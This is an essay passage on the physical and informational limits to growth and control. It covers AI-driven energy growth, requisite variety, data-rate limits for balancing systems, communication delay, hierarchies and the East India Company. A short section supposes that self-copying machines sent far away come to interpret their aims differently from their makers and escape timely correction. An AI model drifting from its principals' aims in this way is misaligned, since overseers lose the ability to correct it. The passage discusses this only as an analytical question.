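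The geometry of expansion would let a civilization reaching the cage slow its growth gradually. If it expanded at the speed of light, its growth rate would take 150 years to fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and people near the frontier could keep expanding after those at the centre had stopped. McInnes thought the change would be more abrupt, with the civilization either collapsing or agreeing to control its growth, as *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* explains. Dutil and Dumas describe how the people of Tikopia, a small Pacific island, kept their population at around 1,300 for centuries and survived there for three millennia, partly through infanticide and strict rules about who could have children. This is evidence that a society can last without growth, but not that the change is easy.

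### Would AI bring the limits closer?

Nachtrieb, of MIT's business school, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, argue that AI could bring all of these limits much closer. They write the time to a ceiling as t = k/r, where k depends mainly on the logarithm of how far away the ceiling is. They then compare growth of 1 per cent a year with 15 per cent, the rate at which they say AI's electricity use has grown over the last five years:

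| Limit | Years at 1% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to the boiling point of water | 1,000 | 67 |
| The oceans' deuterium runs out | 1,930 | 147 |
| The Sun's output | 3,060 | 204 |
| The frontier reaches the speed of light | 4,360 | 237 |

These results apply 15 per cent growth to all of humanity's energy use, although Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of electricity at only 1.5 per cent in 2024. Correcting this makes little difference. Starting from data centres' share of the total energy supply, about 0.7 per cent, would add 33 years to most of the times in the last column.

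The assumption that growth stays at 15 per cent is much weaker. Growth at that rate would increase energy use about 22,000-fold in 67 years. The evidence for the assumption covers a few years in a small industry that could expand by taking electricity from a much larger supply. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, more efficient computers and a shortage of human-written text for training, but their calculations leave all of these out.

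Earlier forecasts had the same problem. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used an annual growth rate of 7 per cent for energy use, which matched the data he had. At that rate, energy use would have grown about 30-fold in fifty years, but it grew less than threefold.

Balbi and Lingam's heat limit, by contrast, is too lenient, because people could not live through most of the warming that would come before the surface reached 100 °C. In their model, growth of 15 per cent a year would produce 6 degrees of warming after about 42 years.

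Such rapid growth is also physically possible. If an automated economy could double its energy use every year, after 13 years it would use energy as fast as the Earth absorbs it from sunlight, and after 44 years as fast as the Sun emits it. Nachtrieb and Smith are right that people would reach the limits much sooner with faster growth, but they give little reason to expect 15 per cent growth to last for decades.

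Pueyo makes a similar point about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at pursuing virtually any goal. He expects that it would loosen the limits on growth at first, but that faster growth could soon use up the gain. For example, a thousandfold increase in the available energy would last 345 years at 2 per cent growth but only 46 years at 15 per cent.

### Spreading out without using much more energy

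The light-speed argument assumes that a civilization's energy use and its extent grow together. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, argue that either can grow without the other. People might spread through the solar system while using little more energy than they do now, or use far more energy without spreading further.

They plot energy use against the radius of the region from which a civilization can obtain resources. A line through the Kardashev types marks what they call the luminosity limit, the most energy that a civilization could get from starlight in a region of a given size. They then compare this line with ten scenarios for humanity in 1,000 years. Five of the scenarios show the range:

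| Scenario | Energy use (present = 1) | Extent | Average yearly growth in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 0.05 | Earth | −0.3% |
| Golden Age | 1.3 | Venus to Neptune | 0.03% |
| Wild West | 13 | Earth to the asteroid belt | 0.26% |
| Sword of Damocles | 33 | Venus to the Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 0.35% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 17,000 | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind | 1% |

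All ten scenarios are below the luminosity limit, most of them far below. Only Deus Ex Machina, in which AI systems expand through the solar system, uses more energy than a Type I civilization (about 500 times present use in this comparison). In the Golden Age scenario, people can obtain resources from Venus to Neptune but use only a third more energy than today.

The luminosity limit is a rough guide, not a strict physical limit. It assigns a Type II civilization a region that extends to the outer reaches of the solar wind, but a Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would capture all of the Sun's light, about 8,000 times as much energy as the limit allows for that radius. This does not affect the main argument, because it is another case in which energy use and extent do not rise together.

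A civilization could also exceed the luminosity limit by using a star's matter as fuel faster than the star burns it. Gurses notes that fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7 per cent of its rest energy, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release between 6 and 32 per cent. Vidal has suggested that some pairs of stars, in which one pulls matter from the other, might be living or technological systems, though there is no evidence that any of them are. Using more power would consume the star sooner, and even a thousand times the Sun's output would support only another 345 years of 2 per cent growth.

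The ten scenarios can show that a future with wide settlement and modest energy use is internally consistent, but not that humanity is likely to stay below the limit. Researchers built them by combining different political, economic, social and technological conditions, removing contradictory combinations, and working out what kind of world would result. Nobody drew the scenarios at random from all possible futures or gave them probabilities, so the fact that nine of the ten stay below Type I energy use does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that humanity will.

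The choice of scenarios also affects the result. Haqq-Misra and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias, since in all ten scenarios humans have not become a new species and Earth still has a biosphere. These conditions rule out many of the futures in which energy use grows fastest, such as one where people sacrifice the Earth for industry.

### What the limits leave open

Energy supply, waste heat and the speed of light limit how much power people can use and how much matter they can reach in a given time, but they do not determine how useful or varied the results will be. Gurses's scale does not measure usefulness either, because it counts a random pattern and a working machine equally if they contain the same number of specified bits. A civilization whose power use had stopped growing could still replace its machines with better ones, cure more diseases or write different books.

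Pueyo compares economies to ecosystems. When an ecosystem reaches the limits of its environment, its total production levels off or falls, but species that process more information often replace the earlier ones. He thinks economic output could likewise keep rising without more energy or material, for instance through trade in online services.

But he doubts that everyone would benefit. If online services grew enormously while land and energy still limited the supply of food, competition for land and energy could push food prices up as fast as total income. People who received only a tiny share of that income might then be unable to buy enough to eat, however large the economy became.

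## Limits set by information, delay and coordination

An agent with plenty of energy can still lack control because it has too little information, too few responses or too long a delay. A driver can't follow a winding road if they are blindfolded, if the steering wheel turns only fully left or fully right, or if they see the road on a screen two seconds late. A bigger engine wouldn't help in any of these cases.

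### Responses and disturbances

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out the principle of requisite variety, which is that a controller needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter. Suppose that the flow into a lake can take six values and that the gate of its dam has three settings. The table gives the inflow minus the release, in hundreds of cubic metres per second:

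| Inflow | Gate releases 1 | Gate releases 3 | Gate releases 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| 6 | +5 | +3 | +1 |

The operator wants the lake to stay level, which means an outcome of 0. That is possible for inflows of 1, 3 and 5. For the other three, the closest outcome is a gain or loss of 1. Every number within a column is different, so each setting can produce a given outcome for only one inflow, and three settings can produce it for at most three. In any table of this kind,

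number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

If a lake has six possible inflows and its gate has three settings, at least two different lake levels remain possible. The operator needs six settings to hold the lake at the same level every time. A gate ten times as large would not help if it still had only three settings.

No invention can overturn this rule, because it follows from the arithmetic of the table, but engineers can change the table. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation, subtracts a term for buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. For example, a very large lake would hardly rise during a few hours of surplus inflow, so its operator could ignore brief changes. Buffering often takes more material, such as a larger reservoir or a thicker wall, so an agent can sometimes make up for limited control with greater physical scale.

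The operator also has to know which setting suits which inflow. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a successful regulator must form a model of its surroundings. At this dam, a list matching six inflows to six settings would be a sufficient model.

### What one bit of information can do

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller gains by observing a system. They measured the system's disorder by its entropy in bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify its state. Their result is

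disorder removed with observation ≤ most disorder removable without observation + information gathered.

Each bit that the controller learns about the system therefore removes at most one extra bit of disorder.

Their example is a two-state system, such as a switch, that the controller can only leave alone or flip. If the switch is equally likely to be on or off, flipping it without looking leaves its state just as uncertain. A controller that looks first gains one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up on, which removes one bit of disorder. If the switch was already on 90 per cent of the time, its disorder was only 0.47 bits, and the controller can remove no more than that by looking.

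A controller that could force the switch on from either position would not need to know its current position. The piston that sets a one-molecule memory to "left" works this way, but it has to release heat. Knowing the current position can therefore reduce the heat that control must release.

The proof doesn't assume any particular kind of controller, so better technology cannot get around the limit. Control also requires more than removing disorder. The system has to end up in the desired state, and a switch that is certainly off has no disorder but is in the wrong state if somebody wants it on. Control can also require physical force, so a person who knows exactly where a falling boulder is may not be strong enough to stop it.

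Researchers have since found related limits, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), including one on how steady a living cell can keep the number of its molecules. In 2010, Ioannis Lestas and colleagues showed that halving the random variation in that number can take 16 times as many signalling events.

### Balancing a pole

Some systems keep producing new disorder, so the controller needs a steady supply of information. One example is a light, one-metre-tall pole with a weight at the top, balanced on a movable base. Without correction, a small lean grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every √(L/g) seconds, where L is the height and g is gravitational acceleration. On Earth that is √(1/9.8), or about 0.32 seconds.

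Any uncertainty about the lean grows at the same rate, doubling every 0.22 seconds. One bit of information can at best halve the uncertainty, so the controller needs at least 1/0.22, or about 4.5, bits per second to keep up. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) gives the general result, in which the minimum depends only on how fast the system's unstable motions grow, so a stronger motor under the pole would not lower it.

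Most research on this limit is theoretical, but *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels* (2019) tested it on a laboratory pendulum. *Exploiting timing information in event-triggered stabilization of linear systems with disturbances* (2018) gives figures for a pendulum that needed 10.56 bits per second. When the delay was very short, the experimenters kept it upright while sending only 8.66 bits per second. The limit still held because the sensor sent a message only when the controller's estimate had drifted too far, so the time at which each message arrived also carried information.

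Balancing a one-metre pole requires a very low data rate. Voyager 1's link to Earth, at about 160 bits per second, could carry enough information to balance 35 such poles, but its signals take a day to arrive.

### The same pole on the Moon

Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so the pole falls more slowly. Its lean takes 0.79 seconds to grow by a factor of e, and the minimum data rate drops to 1.8 bits per second. But a person steering it from Earth would see each movement 1.3 seconds late, and the correction would take another 1.3 seconds to arrive. In those 2.6 seconds, the lean grows by a factor of

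e^(2.6/0.79) ≈ 27.

An unexpected lean of one degree would therefore reach about 27 degrees before the first correction arrived. Under Earth's gravity, with the same delay, the same lean would grow about 3,500-fold, so the pole would hit the ground first.

A simple controller, which reacts only to the lean and how fast it is changing, can balance a pole only if the pole is taller than the distance an object would fall during the delay. The minimum height is about 5.5 metres for a pole on the Moon steered from Earth. For a person on Earth with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it is 20 centimetres, which helps explain why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. A more sophisticated controller could predict the effect of commands still on their way to the Moon, but not a random knock, whose effect would still grow 27-fold before any response arrived.

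A delay does much less harm if errors grow slowly. Voyager 1 coasts on a predictable path, so its engineers can wait two days for the result of a command. Driving on Mars is harder, even though a signal takes only 6 to 44 minutes to get there and back. Engineers usually send the Perseverance rover a plan once a Martian day, and the rover can find its own way around rocks.

The same problem arose when NASA's DART spacecraft approached the asteroid Dimorphos. A signal took about 73 seconds to travel to Earth and back, and in that time the spacecraft covered 450 kilometres, about 3,000 times the asteroid's width. NASA had therefore programmed it to steer itself from about four hours before impact. People can choose where a distant machine goes, but the machine has to respond on its own to anything that changes faster than a signal can make the round trip.

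### Size against speed in a large computer

The same problem arises inside a large machine. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares a computer's size with the speed of its parts, using the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time for one step).

If S is 1, a signal crosses the system in one step. Sandberg estimates that the human brain has an S of about 1, because its signals travel 0.1 metres at about 100 metres per second and its cells take about a thousandth of a second per step. In a supercomputer 30 metres across, where signals travel at two-thirds of the speed of light and processors run two billion steps per second, S is 300. A processor at one end that needs data from the other has to wait at least 600 steps for the request and the reply.

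A human mind acts as a whole over roughly a tenth of a second, in which light travels 30,000 kilometres. Sandberg concludes that a computer running such a mind at normal speed could not extend much farther than that. If the mind ran a thousand times as fast, the limit would be 30 kilometres.

Packing the parts more tightly shortens the delays but makes it harder to remove heat. Sandberg calculates that a solid sphere releasing one watt per cubic metre could have a radius of at most 170 kilometres if its surface had to stay below 1,000 kelvin.

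One of the computers he imagines is a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross it. If its switches took a billionth of a second per step, 60 million steps would pass before one side could affect the other. Because of this delay, the many fast minds that the ball could contain could not act together as one fast mind.

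Sandberg's remedy is to arrange the system in layers. People can react quickly because specialised parts of the brain handle most perception and movement, while slower processes step in to guide those parts. He suggests that much larger minds could work the same way, with more layers. The top layer would still be slow, so it could set general aims but not respond to each event.

### Haff's rules for large technological systems

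Peter Haff thinks that people greatly overestimate their control of the technosphere, of which they are themselves a part. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, gives six rules, two of which bear directly on control:

- *The rule of impotence*: most people cannot significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems.
- *The rule of control*: a person cannot control a technological system that has a larger number of behaviours than the person has.

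Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, gives saboteurs as an exception to the rule of impotence, since a few of them can black out part of a country. But this is only influence over the grid, not control, unless they can also choose what happens next.

Haff accepts that people can control a complicated machine if its designers matched it to its crew's abilities, but he writes that the whole technosphere "is not a giant version of a navy ship". It grew piecemeal, and nobody designed its controls. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) uses Ashby's principle to argue that the system probably has more ways of behaving than any would-be controllers know about or could regulate. In *Technosphere Now*, Haff (2018) adds that nobody can list all its possible future states, which makes it unpredictable except over short periods. A further problem,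 which follows from Conant and Ashby's result, is that a controller without a good model will choose the wrong responses.

Haff's wording of the rule of control is too strong, because requisite variety applies only to disturbances that affect what the agent wants to control. For example, a dam operator can set the flow even though the water can swirl in far more ways than the operator can act.

Haff's argument is more convincing for the technosphere as a whole, but even there people have some control. Renn, in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*, agrees that the technosphere organises itself but thinks people can still shape it, because its structures change gradually and sometimes break down. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, governments phased out nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although manufacturers around the world had depended on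 them. This is strong evidence that people can deliberately change a worldwide technology. It doesn't contradict the rule of impotence, because the governments of many countries acted together.

Mendes cites other critics who object that Haff's view conflicts with the humanistic aims of sustainable development. Haff replies that physical necessity determines which of those aims are achievable. He is right that a theory's unwelcome implications don't make it false, but his rules don't show which aims are unachievable. Deutsch would expect better knowledge to overcome many of these obstacles.

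### Orders passed down a hierarchy

One person cannot direct a large population in detail. Speech conveys roughly 40 bits of information per second, so a ruler who gave orders for ten hours a day could convey about 1.4 million bits daily. At that rate, the ruler would need about 16 years to give each of 8.2 billion people a single yes-or-no instruction.

A hierarchy lets rulers reach more people by having others interpret their orders and fill in the details. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled what happens if some of the leader's intention is lost at each level. The table assumes that each manager directs ten people and that 90 per cent of the intention survives each step:

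| Workers at the bottom | Steps from the leader | Share of their work that follows the leader's intention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 73% |
| 1 million | 6 | 53% |
| 1 billion | 9 | 39% |

The leader of a billion workers still directs far more work than the leader of a thousand, since each extra level multiplies the work directed by nine instead of ten. In this model, hierarchy sets no maximum size for an organisation. But the leader of a larger organisation has less control over each worker, and the organisation needs about one manager for every nine workers. If reports and orders took a day to pass each level, the leader of a billion workers would need 18 days to respond to an event at the bottom.

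If each manager directed more people, fewer levels would be needed. With 30 people per manager, six steps would reach 729 million workers. But each worker would get about a third as much of the manager's attention, and managers might miss more of the problems below them.

### The East India Company

Delegates may also have their own aims, which economists call the principal–agent problem. It is worst when the delegate knows more about local conditions than the person giving the orders, as usually happens over long distances.

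In the late eighteenth century, the 24 directors of the English East India Company tried to rule large parts of India from London by letter. A ship took roughly six months each way, so a reply could take more than a year. The company's employees had often gone to India to make their fortunes, and many traded on their own account.

In 1764 the East India Company's directors in London ordered their employees in Bengal to sign agreements not to accept large gifts from Indian rulers. The order reached Calcutta in January 1765. Within weeks, members of the company's council there helped install a new ruler of Bengal and accepted gifts from him worth well over £100,000. Despite their authority over the council, the directors could not enforce the ban in time.

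Officials in London had similar trouble preventing wars. In 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, still conquered or annexed large territories, and the cost added heavily to the company's debts. The directors objected, but much of the fighting was over by the time he left in 1805.

The company's growth therefore doesn't show that 24 people in London controlled events in India. But the employees' freedom had advantages. The sociologist Emily Erikson argues that ships' captains who traded for themselves found profitable ports and helped the company's network grow. The captains could act on local information that the directors didn't have.

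It isn't clear how much of the employees' disobedience was due to slow communication, because employees with the same private interests might also have disobeyed a nearby office. By 1870 telegraph messages between Britain and India took only hours, but the British government had taken over from the East India Company in 1858, so there is no simple comparison of the company before and after the telegraph.

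### Copies that drift apart

An agent might try to avoid disloyal delegates by sending exact copies of itself, or machines with identical instructions. Copying errors need not be a serious problem. If the instructions contain 10^12 bits and copying gets one bit in 10^10 wrong, a single copy would have about 100 errors. Making three independent copies and using the majority value for each bit would reduce the chance of even one error to about 3 in 100 million.

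Copies could still come to differ because they learn different things. A copy would have to learn to deal with local conditions that its makers had not foreseen, but learning might also lead it to interpret its aims differently. Two copies 100 light years apart would need 200 years to exchange a question and an answer, and both might have changed a great deal by then.

One remedy would be to lock the machine's aims and let everything else change. The machine could check that the text of its instructions still matched the original, but this would not show whether it still applied them in the same way, just as two courts can reach different decisions from the same law. The risk is lower for a machine that only has to build a telescope than for one that has to govern a settlement, because its instructions leave less to misinterpret.

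### Local feedback, shared rules and markets

Many systems work well without a central controller that responds to every event. A thermostat that checks a room every 15 minutes selects whether the heating is on or off about 35,000 times a year. The owner who sets it to one of 16 temperatures supplies only four bits of information. Ashby compared such devices to power amplifiers, with the designers' earlier work in place of the energy supply.

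Modular design extends this to larger systems by dividing them into parts that can handle most problems on their own. In a European power grid, for example, all the generators turn in step at a rate that corresponds to 50 hertz. When people use more electricity than the power stations supply, the generators slow down slightly. Each station can detect this and raise its output without waiting for an order. With a typical setting, a fall of 0.1 hertz makes a station add 5 per cent of its full output, if it has that much in reserve. The control room staff can spend their time on slower decisions, such as which stations to run tomorrow.

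Shared rules can also make many parts fail together, even when each part follows them correctly. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the grid frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few installations, but by about 2011 there were so many that they could all have switched off at once, removing more power than the European grid kept in reserve for sudden losses. The authorities had to arrange for several hundred thousand installations to be modified.

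Markets coordinate people who have different aims. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. As the price rises, users economise, even if few of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. No central office has to collect their local knowledge. But a market by itself isn't directed toward a total chosen in advance, so it coordinates people without giving anyone control of the result.

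A government can set a target and let companies choose how to meet it. In 1990 the United States passed a law to reduce the sulphur dioxide from its power stations to 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. It issued a limited number of permits and let companies trade them. Some companies installed equipment to clean their smoke, while others burned coal with less sulphur or bought permits. Emissions fell below the target in 2007, three years before the final limit took effect.

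### Whether the small agent is still in control

An agent that leaves the details to others can still control the result if a different choice by that agent would reliably have led to a different result. In this sense, a thermostat's owner controls the temperature of the room. American legislators controlled the national total of sulphur dioxide emissions, though not the emissions of each power station. DART's team chose which asteroid to hit, and the spacecraft's software carried out that choice. The East India Company's directors did not control Wellesley's wars, which he fought against their wishes.

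The amount of control may be small even when the system is very large. Setting a thermostat counts as only four of Gurses's control operations, however many times the heating then switches on and off. A few people can control a few properties of an enormous system in the same way. To specify millions of its details independently, they would need to supply millions of bits themselves or let others choose. Those other choices are easy to overlook. Sandberg notes that the conscious mind seems to take credit for actions that faster parts of the brain have already begun, though researchers dispute the experiments behind this claim. The head of a large organisation could similarly take credit for choices that other people made.

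Local control still needs a large support base. The limit on sulphur dioxide worked because power stations had instruments to measure their emissions, officials checked the records and courts could enforce penalties.

Finally, the agent may want to change the target later, and distance can delay that change. A building's owner can turn the thermostat down at any time, but a new order to a self-governing machine at a star 100 light years away would take at least 100 years to arrive. The senders would then wait at least another 100 years to learn whether the machine had obeyed.
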